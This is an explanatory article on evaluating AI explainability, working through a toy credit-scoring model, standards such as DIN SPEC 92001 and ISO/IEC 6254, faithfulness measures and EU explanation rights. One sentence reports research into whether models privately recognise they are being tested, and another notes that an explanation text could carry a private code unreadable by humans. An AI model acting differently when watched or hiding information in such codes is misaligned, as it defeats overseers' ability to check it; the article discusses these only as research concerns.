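# Evaluating the Explainability of AI Models Alongside Correctness and Robustness

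## What explainability means and how it differs from correctness and robustness

Explainability is the extent to which particular people can understand, for a particular purpose, why an AI model behaves as it does. Developers, auditors and regulators also judge models on correctness, which is how often their outputs match the right answer, and robustness, which is how well those outputs hold up when inputs or conditions change. Explainability is needed because machine-learning models derive their behaviour from examples, rather than from rules that programmers write and can look up later. A large model stores the result as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to support diagnosis. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, are the largest and among the hardest to understand. Research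 on making these systems understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI.

### The three criteria in the standards

The DIN SPEC 92001 series, published by the German standards institute DIN, covers all three criteria. A DIN SPEC is lighter than a full standard, and a consortium can write one within months. Part 1 (DIN, 2019) lays out a general model of AI quality. *Ensuring AI quality*, DIN's short account of Part 1, lists the model's three pillars as functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. Part 3, *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023), replaces "comprehensibility" with "explainability" and names robustness, explainability and performance as the general quality criteria for AI.

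Correctness is the core of what DIN calls performance. An evaluator measures it by counting how often the model's outputs match the known right answers, or labels, for a set of cases. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, similarly describes the goal as outputs that are correct against a known ground truth or a defined target. For a credit model, the labels are records of who repaid. These records are rarely complete, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but everyone agrees on what a label would be.

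An evaluator measures robustness by introducing a disturbance and observing how it affects the outputs. DIN's *Robust AI*, which describes Part 2 of the series, distinguishes disturbances that an attacker has mathematically optimised to make the model fail from those that occur naturally, such as noisy signals or poor data. The OECD's *DIN SPEC 92001-2* entry in its catalogue of AI tools calls robustness to the first kind adversarial robustness and robustness to the second corruption robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes disturbances that affect the training data or the model itself, as well as those in the input.

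The international reference for explainability is Technical Specification 6254, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC published jointly in September 2025. Under its definition, a system is explainable when it allows "a given human audience" to understand why it behaves as it does (ISO/IEC, 2025). The definitions of correctness and robustness do not refer to an audience.

The DIN series is more specific about robustness than about explainability. Part 2 contains 53 technical requirements for robustness, which give an evaluator a list to start from. Part 3 is a general guide to promoting explainability and explicitly not a requirements specification, according to the AI Standards Hub's entry *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023). Robustness is still not a solved matter. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be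 robust but underspecifies both what robustness means and how to assess it.

### What it is to understand a model

A very small credit model makes the ideas easier to follow. It gives each applicant a denial score, and a higher score means a stronger case for refusal:

denial score = 0.1 + 0.7 × max(D, M) + 0.1 × H

D stands for high debt, M for missed payments and H for a short credit history. Each is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not, so max(D, M), the larger of D and M, is 1 if the applicant has high debt, missed payments or both. An applicant with none of the problems scores 0.1, and one with only a short history scores 0.2. An applicant with high debt, missed payments or both scores 0.8, or 0.9 with a short history as well.

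Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output, say what caused that output, and know what change would alter it. These abilities differ in strength, and people can have the weaker ones without the stronger ones.

A person can predict a model's outputs well while being wrong about how the model produces them. If nearly every applicant with high debt has also missed payments, a loan officer who has watched a few hundred cases may come to believe that the score depends on missed payments and credit history, and not on debt. This belief is false, but it gives the right prediction almost every time. It fails for the rare applicant with high debt and no missed payments, for whom the officer expects a score of 0.1 and the model gives 0.8.

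To find causes, the officer has to change one input and hold the others fixed. Switching D from 0 to 1 for an applicant with no missed payments raises the score by 0.7, so debt does affect the score. Switching M from 0 to 1 for an applicant with no debt has the same effect. Both findings are true, but the officer can still give bad advice to an applicant with both debt and missed payments who asks how to lower a score of 0.9. Paying off the debt or clearing the missed payments alone changes nothing, because the other keeps max(D, M) at 1. The applicant has to do both to bring the score down to 0.2.

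*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ordering to research on the internals of language models. The ordering comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "causal ladder" runs from association (does A go with B?) through intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for one rung does not support a claim on the next. In the paper's example, a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers may find internal activity that goes along with refusals, then alter that activity and observe more refusals. Neither result shows whether a given alteration would have produced a refusal on the one harmful prompt that the model failed to refuse. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe associations in the language of intervention or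 counterfactuals, and they regard counterfactual claims about a model's internals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

Counterfactual claims about inputs are easier to check, because anyone who can run the model can change the input and see the output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point about its own tests of explanations. An LLM can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so checking a claim about one takes several runs instead of one.

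### Why explainability needs a different kind of evaluation

An evaluator measures correctness by comparing outputs with labels, and robustness by comparing outputs before and after a change. If a clerk wrongly enters high debt for an applicant with no other problems, the toy score jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, but the same mistake has no effect for an applicant with missed payments. The evaluator can measure both properties without asking who will read the score or why.

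Explainability involves a model, an explanation and a person with a purpose, and problems can arise between any two of them. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use three criteria to distinguish these problems. Predictive accuracy, or correctness, is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genomics model, and the explanations they get should differ in content but remain consistent with one another.

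Attempts to define explainability formally have concluded that it depends on the audience. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system is explainable only in certain respects and to a certain group. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four definitions from the literature and merged them into one that defines an explanation as information that contributes to a target-group representative's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. They add that a full definition should also require the explanation to be correct, since contributing to understanding does not guarantee correctness.

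ISO and IEC call explainability a property of the system, whereas Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, deny that it is a property of the model alone. The two positions are close, because the ISO/IEC definition already includes the audience. Under either one, a single explainability grade for a model is incomplete unless it specifies a reader and a purpose. Part 3 of the DIN series (DIN, 2023) lists technical illiteracy, intentional obfuscation and system complexity as the sources of opacity. Only complexity lies in the model, so a company could make the same model more explainable by teaching its staff or by no longer hiding how the model works.

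The other difficulty is that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that "ground truth" can mean either the features that cause the outcome in the world or the features that influence the model. An explanation of a model should be judged against the features that influence the model. Even if a short credit history has no bearing on whether people repay, a correct explanation of the toy model must report that a short history adds 0.1, because it does in that model. That report is useful because it reveals a flaw in the model.

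This rules out relying on an expert's opinion of what ought to matter, which is the most convenient substitute for an answer key. Yet when Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, 44.1% reported checking explanations against expert knowledge. Such a check can reveal that either the model or the explanation is bad, but not which one.

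For the toy model, an explanation can be checked against the formula itself. For a neural network, engineers can print out every number and still not know the reasons for an output in terms that a person could use, so evaluators rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. The obvious test is to remove a feature and see whether the output changes, but with real data something has to replace the feature, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore build artificial datasets in which they can remove a component cleanly. They also cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, which suggests how far the field is from agreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria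 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation. The lack of a reference to check against is worst where explanations would be most valuable. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which has used interpretability tools to investigate whether its models privately recognise that they are being tested, a finding that no other method can confirm.

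### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly. Examples include the toy credit model, short checklists with points, and small decision trees. In a March 2025 draft of their specification, ISO/IEC note that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even if someone can inspect all of it. People disagree about whether lenders and others give up accuracy by choosing simple models. LLM developers do not currently have that choice because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues observe, nobody knows how to build an LLM that is interpretable by design.

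The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The main kinds differ in the form of their answer, and the table shows what the applicant who scores 0.9 might receive from each. Data attribution and concept-based explanation require a model that has learned from data, so the examples for these two use a hypothetical neural network that gives the same scores as the formula.

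| Kind of explanation | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input feature's share in the output | High debt 0.35, missed payments 0.35, short history 0.1 |
| Rationale | The subset of input features that mattered | High debt and missed payments |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the output | With neither high debt nor missed payments, the score would have been 0.2 |
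| Natural-language explanation | Reasons in ordinary sentences | "Your debts and missed payments suggest a high risk of default" |
| Data attribution | The training examples that did most to shape the output | A list of past borrowers whose defaults pushed the score up |
| Concept-based explanation | A recognisable concept in the model's internal activity | A pattern of activity that appears whenever an applicant shows signs of financial distress |

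The attribution numbers are Shapley values, which are commonly calculated by starting from an applicant with no problems, adding the problems one at a time, and averaging each one's effect over every possible order. High debt raises the score by 0.7 if it is added before missed payments and by nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is 0.35. The numbers add up to 0.8, the difference in score between this applicant and one with no problems. Paying off the debt would not lower the score at all, though a reader could easily take the numbers to mean that it would lower it by 0.35. The counterfactual explanation addresses the effect of such a change directly, but it leaves out the short history. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes them, counterfactual methods generally look for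 the smallest change that would alter a decision, so they omit anything that made no difference to it.

LLMs have made natural-language explanations the most familiar kind, because the models can write their own. A user can ask a model why it gave an answer, or have it write out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the model's actual behaviour. People can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but they need other evidence to judge faithfulness. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in a letter that a short credit history was the main reason for refusal. Many applicants would find that sensible and accept it, but the score would still have been 0.8 without the short history, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

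Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the explanations LLMs write about their own answers are especially likely to mislead readers, who often find them persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A passage full of medical terms may convince a lay person, while a doctor spots the flaw in it. Most studies of plausibility collect human ratings or compare the model's explanation with one that a person wrote, and neither method shows what produced the output.

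An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate but unusable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one component turns a language model's internal activity into text and another rebuilds the activity from that text. In principle, the text could carry everything the second component needs in a private code, with ordinary words standing for something else, so that it recorded the activity exactly but no human could use it. The paper also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

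Standards do not always enforce the distinction. The ISO/IEC draft separates a rationale, a consideration that actually affected the decision, from a justification, a consideration that would be sufficient for the decision whether or not it played any part. (Machine-learning researchers mostly use "rationale" in the narrower sense given in the table.) The draft's definition of "explanation" covers both. A lender could therefore meet the definition with a justification that misdescribes its model, so meeting it is no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

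### Three levels of evaluation

For testing explanations, most researchers still start from the scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, tests explanations with experts doing the real task. For example, loan officers would review applications with and without the explanations, and the evaluator would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanations with ones that other people have written for the same purpose. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give this approach a basis in decision theory, measuring an explanation's value by how much it can be expected to improve a specified decision. Such experiments provide the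 best evidence that an explanation helps, but they are also the slowest and most expensive to run.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. Researchers call success at this task simulatability. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and say what must change to obtain a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include a simpler exercise in which participants pick the better of two explanations, but this measures little besides plausibility.

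Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how much the output changes when the program deletes the features the explanation marks as important. This takes few resources and is repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question, and they leave open which proxies suit which uses.

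Researchers have mostly not waited for that validation. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found reports of faithfulness tests in 56% of the papers and reports of user studies in only 11%. They did not include human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

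## Deciding who needs an explanation and what for

If a lender asks its developers for "an explainable model", an evaluator has nothing to test, because almost any chart or paragraph about the model would satisfy the request. Software engineers face the same problem when asked for a "fast" website. They can turn that request into a quality requirement by specifying that 95% of pages must load within two seconds on an ordinary phone, because they can then measure the loading time and tell whether the site fails.

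Some software engineers treat explainability the same way, as in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* and the merged definition by Leue and colleagues. Together, these two sources cover who should understand what, and why, but neither specifies how much understanding is enough, and without that threshold no system can fail the requirement. A testable requirement therefore specifies a person, the question they ask, what they must be able to do after the explanation, and a pass mark.

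### Four requirements for the toy credit model

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose denial score is 0.5 or higher. The toy model's formula is 0.1 + 0.7 × max(D, M) + 0.1 × H, so high debt or missed payments alone lead to refusal, but a short credit history alone does not. Four people might need an explanation of this model.

| Person | Question | What the person must be able to do | Pass mark |
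|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model follow the rule we intended? | Tell the intended model from copies in which a colleague has planted a fault | Sorts 19 of 20 copies correctly |
| Loan officer | Should I let this refusal stand? | Find refusals that rest on a wrong entry in the file | Catches 80% of wrong refusals and overturns at most 5% of right ones |
| Auditor | Does the model break the lender's policy for any kind of applicant? | State the score for every combination of the three problems | All eight correct |
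| Refused applicant | Why was I refused, and what can I do about it? | Name a change that would lead to approval | 90% of applicants name a change that works when the evaluator runs the model |

These pass marks are illustrations. Real ones should reflect how much harm a failure does and how well people manage without the explanation. If officers who see only the score and the file already catch 78% of wrong refusals, an explanation that raises this to 80% passes but helps little. The requirement should also set the number of participants. If 18 of 20 applicants succeed, the success rate among all applicants could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Refused applicants may also have views on which failures matter most.

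The wording of the task matters as much as the number. An evaluator can check whether the change an applicant names would reverse a refusal, but cannot observe whether the applicant "understands" the refusal. The task should count only changes that the applicant could make, because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless if it depends on changing something like the person's age.

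### The same explanation for different people

The applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. Feature attribution assigns 0.35 to high debt, 0.35 to missed payments and 0.1 to a short history.

This list works well for the loan officer, but only for refusals. Every recorded problem that raised the score appears with a positive number, so the officer knows which entries to check against the bank statements. But if a clerk overlooks an applicant's high debt, the model gives a score of 0.1 and the list contains only zeros, so nothing prompts the officer to look further. An evaluator who also counted wrong approvals would find this failure, which the requirement in the table does not cover.

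The same list can mislead the applicant. Subtracting 0.35 for the debt and 0.1 for the short history gives a score of 0.45, which would mean approval, but an applicant who fixes both problems and reapplies will score 0.8 and be refused.

The developer cannot rely on this list either. Suppose a colleague plants a fault by making the model add the effects of debt and missed payments, so that the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.35 × D + 0.35 × M + 0.1 × H. The applicant with all three problems still scores 0.9, and the attribution is still 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1. But an applicant with only high debt now scores 0.45 and gets the loan, whereas under the intended model that applicant scores 0.8 and is refused. The developer could find the fault from a second list for that applicant, because high debt would contribute 0.35 instead of 0.7. The developer therefore needs explanations for several well-chosen applicants.

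A counterfactual explanation reverses some of these results. The explanation "With neither high debt nor missed payments, your score would have been 0.2" gives the applicant a change that works, but the auditor learns the scores for only two of the eight combinations and cannot work out what a short history adds. The auditor can calculate all eight scores from the formula, but the formula does not help an applicant who cannot read max(D, M).

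Moshkovitz and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which a heat map correctly marks a lesion that the radiologist had already found on a mammogram. The map would meet a requirement to show where the model found its evidence, but it does not help the radiologist make the diagnosis or decide what to do next.

### Finding out what people need to do

Requirements for explanations of a real model should come from the people who will use them, although an evaluator can invent requirements for a toy model. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses of different levels. Participants looked at a mock screen and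 described what they would want to know and what they would do with that information. The researchers used the transcripts to compile a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions.

Half of the 60 actions are mental, such as comparing a recommendation with other knowledge or deciding whether to use the system. These accounted for 2,190 mentions, compared with 200 for actions within the system and 270 for actions outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. One doctor expected to trust the application more after learning which variables it used. Mental actions are hard to write as requirements, because a false explanation can also raise trust. One solution is to attach a task with a right answer. For example, "compares the recommendation with other knowledge" could become "notices when the recommended dose contradicts the prescribing guideline".

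Much of what the participants wanted had little to do with how the model works. They most often asked for references to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines and state teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what colleagues had decided, and how quickly someone would respond to a report of an error. A loan officer might fail the test in the table because the file lacks a bank statement, and no explanation of the model would fix that. Participants did not distinguish between the model, the explanation and the screen, so developers who hear that "the system" does not suit someone's work have to find out which of the three is the problem.

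Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers use the catalogue to state the action they expect an explanation to lead to, and then check whether it does. In their example, the developers of a tool for child welfare workers expect a risk score to change workers' decisions about which cases to investigate. If the workers report that they need to consult a colleague instead, the developers have designed for the wrong action.

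The catalogue is a good source of candidate requirements, but it is not evidence that any explanation works. Fourteen people described what they would do in an imagined situation, and the researchers did not observe anyone making real decisions with and without an explanation. They also did not interview patients or students, whom these decisions affect.

### How rarely researchers and practitioners set requirements

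Explainability researchers seldom define their goals this precisely. In a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability.

These figures are rough. A language model extracted each paper's claims without checking whether they were sound. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and disagreed with three, an error rate of 12%. That is about as large as the 11% of papers that reported user studies, so the true share could be quite different. But errors of that size cannot explain wider gaps, such as the one between that 11% and the 56% of papers that reported faithfulness tests.

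Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods suggests that practice is no better. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had difficulty explaining the results to end users. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and only four had run a user study. Eighteen had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten cited rigorous research behind it.

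Twenty of the 34 wanted their explanations to increase trust, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could increase trust. In their checklist for explainability papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues give "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim. They want authors to state a precise objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the objective, describe a real use, and evaluate the explanation with people in that setting.

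Because tests with people are expensive, they also propose checking whether a cheap automated measure predicts success at a particular task. For example, a lender could test whether refused applicants do better with shorter explanations. If they do, the lender could measure length instead of testing with people during routine checks, but only for that task.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put this groundwork ahead of inventing more methods, and they respond to objections. One objection is that existing methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard the bad ones and explore. They reply that groundwork means setting goals and tests for future methods, and need not involve proving theorems about current ones. Another objection is that informal methods help practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. They predict that sound principles will bring larger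 gains in the long run. Their own survey gives this objection some support, since 26 of the 34 respondents had found explanation methods at least moderately helpful. They caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The most serious objection is that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep-learning researchers could watch predictive performance improve on shared benchmarks, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure of progress. This is a good answer, and it also shows why pass marks matter, because a lender that writes one for its own model has a limited measure of progress without waiting for a general theory.

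### When an explanation is needed at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in 2017 that a system does not need to explain its outputs if a wrong output has no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that work without explanations include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

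A rough calculation can combine the two conditions. The value of an explanation depends on how many wrong decisions the model makes, how much harm each one does, and what share of them the explanation would help someone correct. If a model wrongly refuses 200 people a year and explanations help half of them get the decision reversed, the benefit is 100 reversals, minus the harm from any correct decisions that people overturn by mistake. If the model wrongly refuses only two people a year, the same explanations lead to one reversal. In a collision-avoidance system, a single error can kill hundreds of people, but the crew have only seconds to react and can't study an explanation in that time, so safety has to come from testing the system beforehand.

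The calculation requires a known error rate, which high-stakes systems often lack. A lender without repayment records for the people it refused does not know how many it refused wrongly, so it cannot cite the model's reliability as a reason not to explain its decisions. A low average error rate also does not help an applicant whose own file contains a mistake. Developers may need explanations of even a very accurate model to find out whether its accuracy depends on a pattern that could disappear.

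Some people need less than a full explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. For example, someone who asks a language model for a historical date may find a link to a reliable source more useful than an account of how the model produced the answer.

### What European law requires

Under European law, the right to an explanation depends on the stakes, and there is no exemption for accurate models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a company makes solely by automated means, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone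 operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Such a statement can be true but useless. The toy model gives high debt and missed payments equal weight, but an applicant who knows only that cannot tell that clearing one of them changes nothing. In CK's case, there were also clear signs that the information was false, because her score suggested very good credit.

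The Court ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This covers most of a testable requirement. The person is whoever the decision concerns, and the question is which of their data the company used and how. Afterwards, the person must be able to express a view on the decision and contest it. The words "actually applied" also rule out an unfaithful explanation. What is missing is a measurable pass mark. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, but a lender cannot tell from this whether six in ten applicants have to understand it or nine in ten. (US law instead requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which calls for a different test.)

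The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since neither is concise and intelligible, and that the complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Austrian court could, however, accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This suits both readers, because CK needs an explanation short enough to act on, while an authority checking whether it is true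 needs the formula and the data.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets out a further right under the EU's AI Act. People significantly affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

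Article 86 also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after seeing the toy model's score, the lender has to explain what part the score played, and no analysis of the model alone can reveal that. BEUC (2026), the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanations must enable people to contest the decision, although the article does not mention this.

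It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but does not list Article 86 among them. However, Article 86 relies on the rules that classify the annex's uses as high-risk, and the regulation postpones those until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that keeps its current model unchanged might therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely.

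A lender that makes fully automated decisions should base its requirement for refused applicants on the GDPR right, which already applies. It may have to revise the requirement later. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.

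## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A lender can test by experiment whether its explanations are faithful. The evaluator picks the output to explain and a score to represent it. For the toy model this is the denial score, and for a classifier it is usually the probability of the answer the model chose. The evaluator then works out what the explanation implies about that score. A rationale that names high debt, for example, could imply that the score depends on debt, or that debt alone would have been enough to produce it. Next, the evaluator removes some features, runs the model again and checks whether the new score fits what the explanation implies. The evaluator averages the results over many applicants, then repeats the test with randomly chosen features to get a baseline that a useful explanation should beat.

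### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two measures for rationales as part of a benchmark for models that classify text. In the formulas, s is the score, x is the full input and R is the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the score falls a long way when the evaluator removes the rationale, which suggests that the model depended on it. Sufficiency is low if the score hardly falls when the evaluator removes everything else, which suggests that the rationale was enough. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency therefore count as good. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, as in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), so readers need to check which version a paper uses.)

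The table applies both measures to the applicant who has all three problems and scores 0.9. Removing a problem means setting it to 0.

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Short history | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| High debt and missed payments | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| High debt and short history | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
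| All three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two measures rank "high debt" and "short history" in opposite orders. High debt has a comprehensiveness of 0 because the missed payments keep the model's score at 0.9 when the debt is removed. Its sufficiency is high because debt alone gives a score of 0.8. A short history has a small effect that no other feature duplicates, so its comprehensiveness is higher, but alone it gives a score of only 0.2. An evaluator who relied on comprehensiveness would prefer a letter that gives the short history as the reason for refusal, even though the lender would have refused this applicant without the short history.

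Longer rationales reduce the problem but do not remove it. Among the pairs, debt with missed payments scores clearly better on comprehensiveness, while debt with a short history scores slightly better on sufficiency. Naming all three problems gives the best result on both measures but does not distinguish the main reasons from the minor one. Evaluators should therefore compare rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues also apply the measures to methods that score every word, by taking the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results.

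Their experiments show why the random baseline matters. LIME is a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. On film reviews, removing the words it chose gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. On a task with pairs of short sentences, the words were chosen using the model's attention weights, which it uses internally to combine information from different words. These words scored 0.105 on comprehensiveness, close to the 0.081 for random words, and did worse than random words on sufficiency, at 0.583 against 0.487.

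The same experiments measure faithfulness separately from plausibility. On articles about clinical trials, attention weights matched the passages marked by human annotators far better than random weights did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match). Yet removing the words with the highest attention weights barely changed the model's output. The model performed poorly on this task, so perhaps no small set of words had much effect on its output. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* also warns that a rationale can resemble a human one without scoring well on either measure of faithfulness.

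### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the choice of features. An attribution also gives each feature a number, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test whether those numbers predict how the score changes:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the list of amounts by which the evaluator lowers each feature. The term φ·I multiplies each attribution by the matching amount and adds the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The square brackets contain the actual fall. The evaluator chooses the set of changes to average over, and a lower average is better. In the toy model, removing one of this applicant's features lowers it from 1 to 0, so the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions for the removed features.

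The next table compares two attributions for the same applicant, with values listed in the order debt, missed payments and short history. The Shapley attribution is (0.35, 0.35, 0.10). The occlusion attribution, which records how far the score falls when each feature is removed on its own, is (0, 0, 0.10).

| Features removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by (0.35, 0.35, 0.10) | Fall predicted by (0, 0, 0.10) |
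|---|---|---|---|
| High debt only, or missed payments only | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Short history only | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High debt and missed payments | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Short history and one of the others | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the Shapley attribution has errors of 0.35, 0.35 and 0, so its infidelity is (0.1225 + 0.1225 + 0) / 3, or about 0.082. Occlusion's infidelity is 0. If the evaluator instead removes debt and missed payments together, infidelity is 0 for the Shapley attribution and 0.49 for occlusion. The average infidelity over all seven possible removals is 0.07 for Shapley and 0.14 for occlusion.

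This reversal follows from results that Yeh and colleagues prove. Occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator removes features one at a time, and Shapley values have the lowest when the evaluator removes sets of features with a particular weighting. The evaluator's choice of removals therefore largely determines which method scores best. The removals should match how readers will use the numbers, so for an applicant who plans to clear only the debt, the evaluator should remove one feature at a time.

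Infidelity can still distinguish between two models that have the same attribution. In the faulty copy of the toy model, which adds the effects of debt and missed payments, this applicant gets the same Shapley attribution as in the intended model. For the faulty copy, the attribution's infidelity is 0 whichever features the evaluator removes. No list of three numbers can achieve this for the intended model, because removing debt or missed payments alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 0.7.

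The measures disagree in other examples too. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and compare three attributions for the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. Which measure an evaluator should use depends on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation.

### Inputs unlike any the model was trained on

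Setting a feature to 0 works in the toy model because its formula gives a sensible score for every combination. This is harder with most models. An income of 0 is itself significant information, a sentence with words missing may be ungrammatical, and an image with grey patches doesn't look like a real photograph.

Unusual combinations of feature values can mislead an evaluator even when each value is ordinary. Nearly every applicant with high debt has also missed payments, so a neural network trained on the lender's records would have had very few examples of people with only one of these problems. Its score for such a person might be nearly arbitrary. If that score is low, the evaluator will conclude that the removed feature was important, when the model was responding to a kind of applicant that was rare in its training data.

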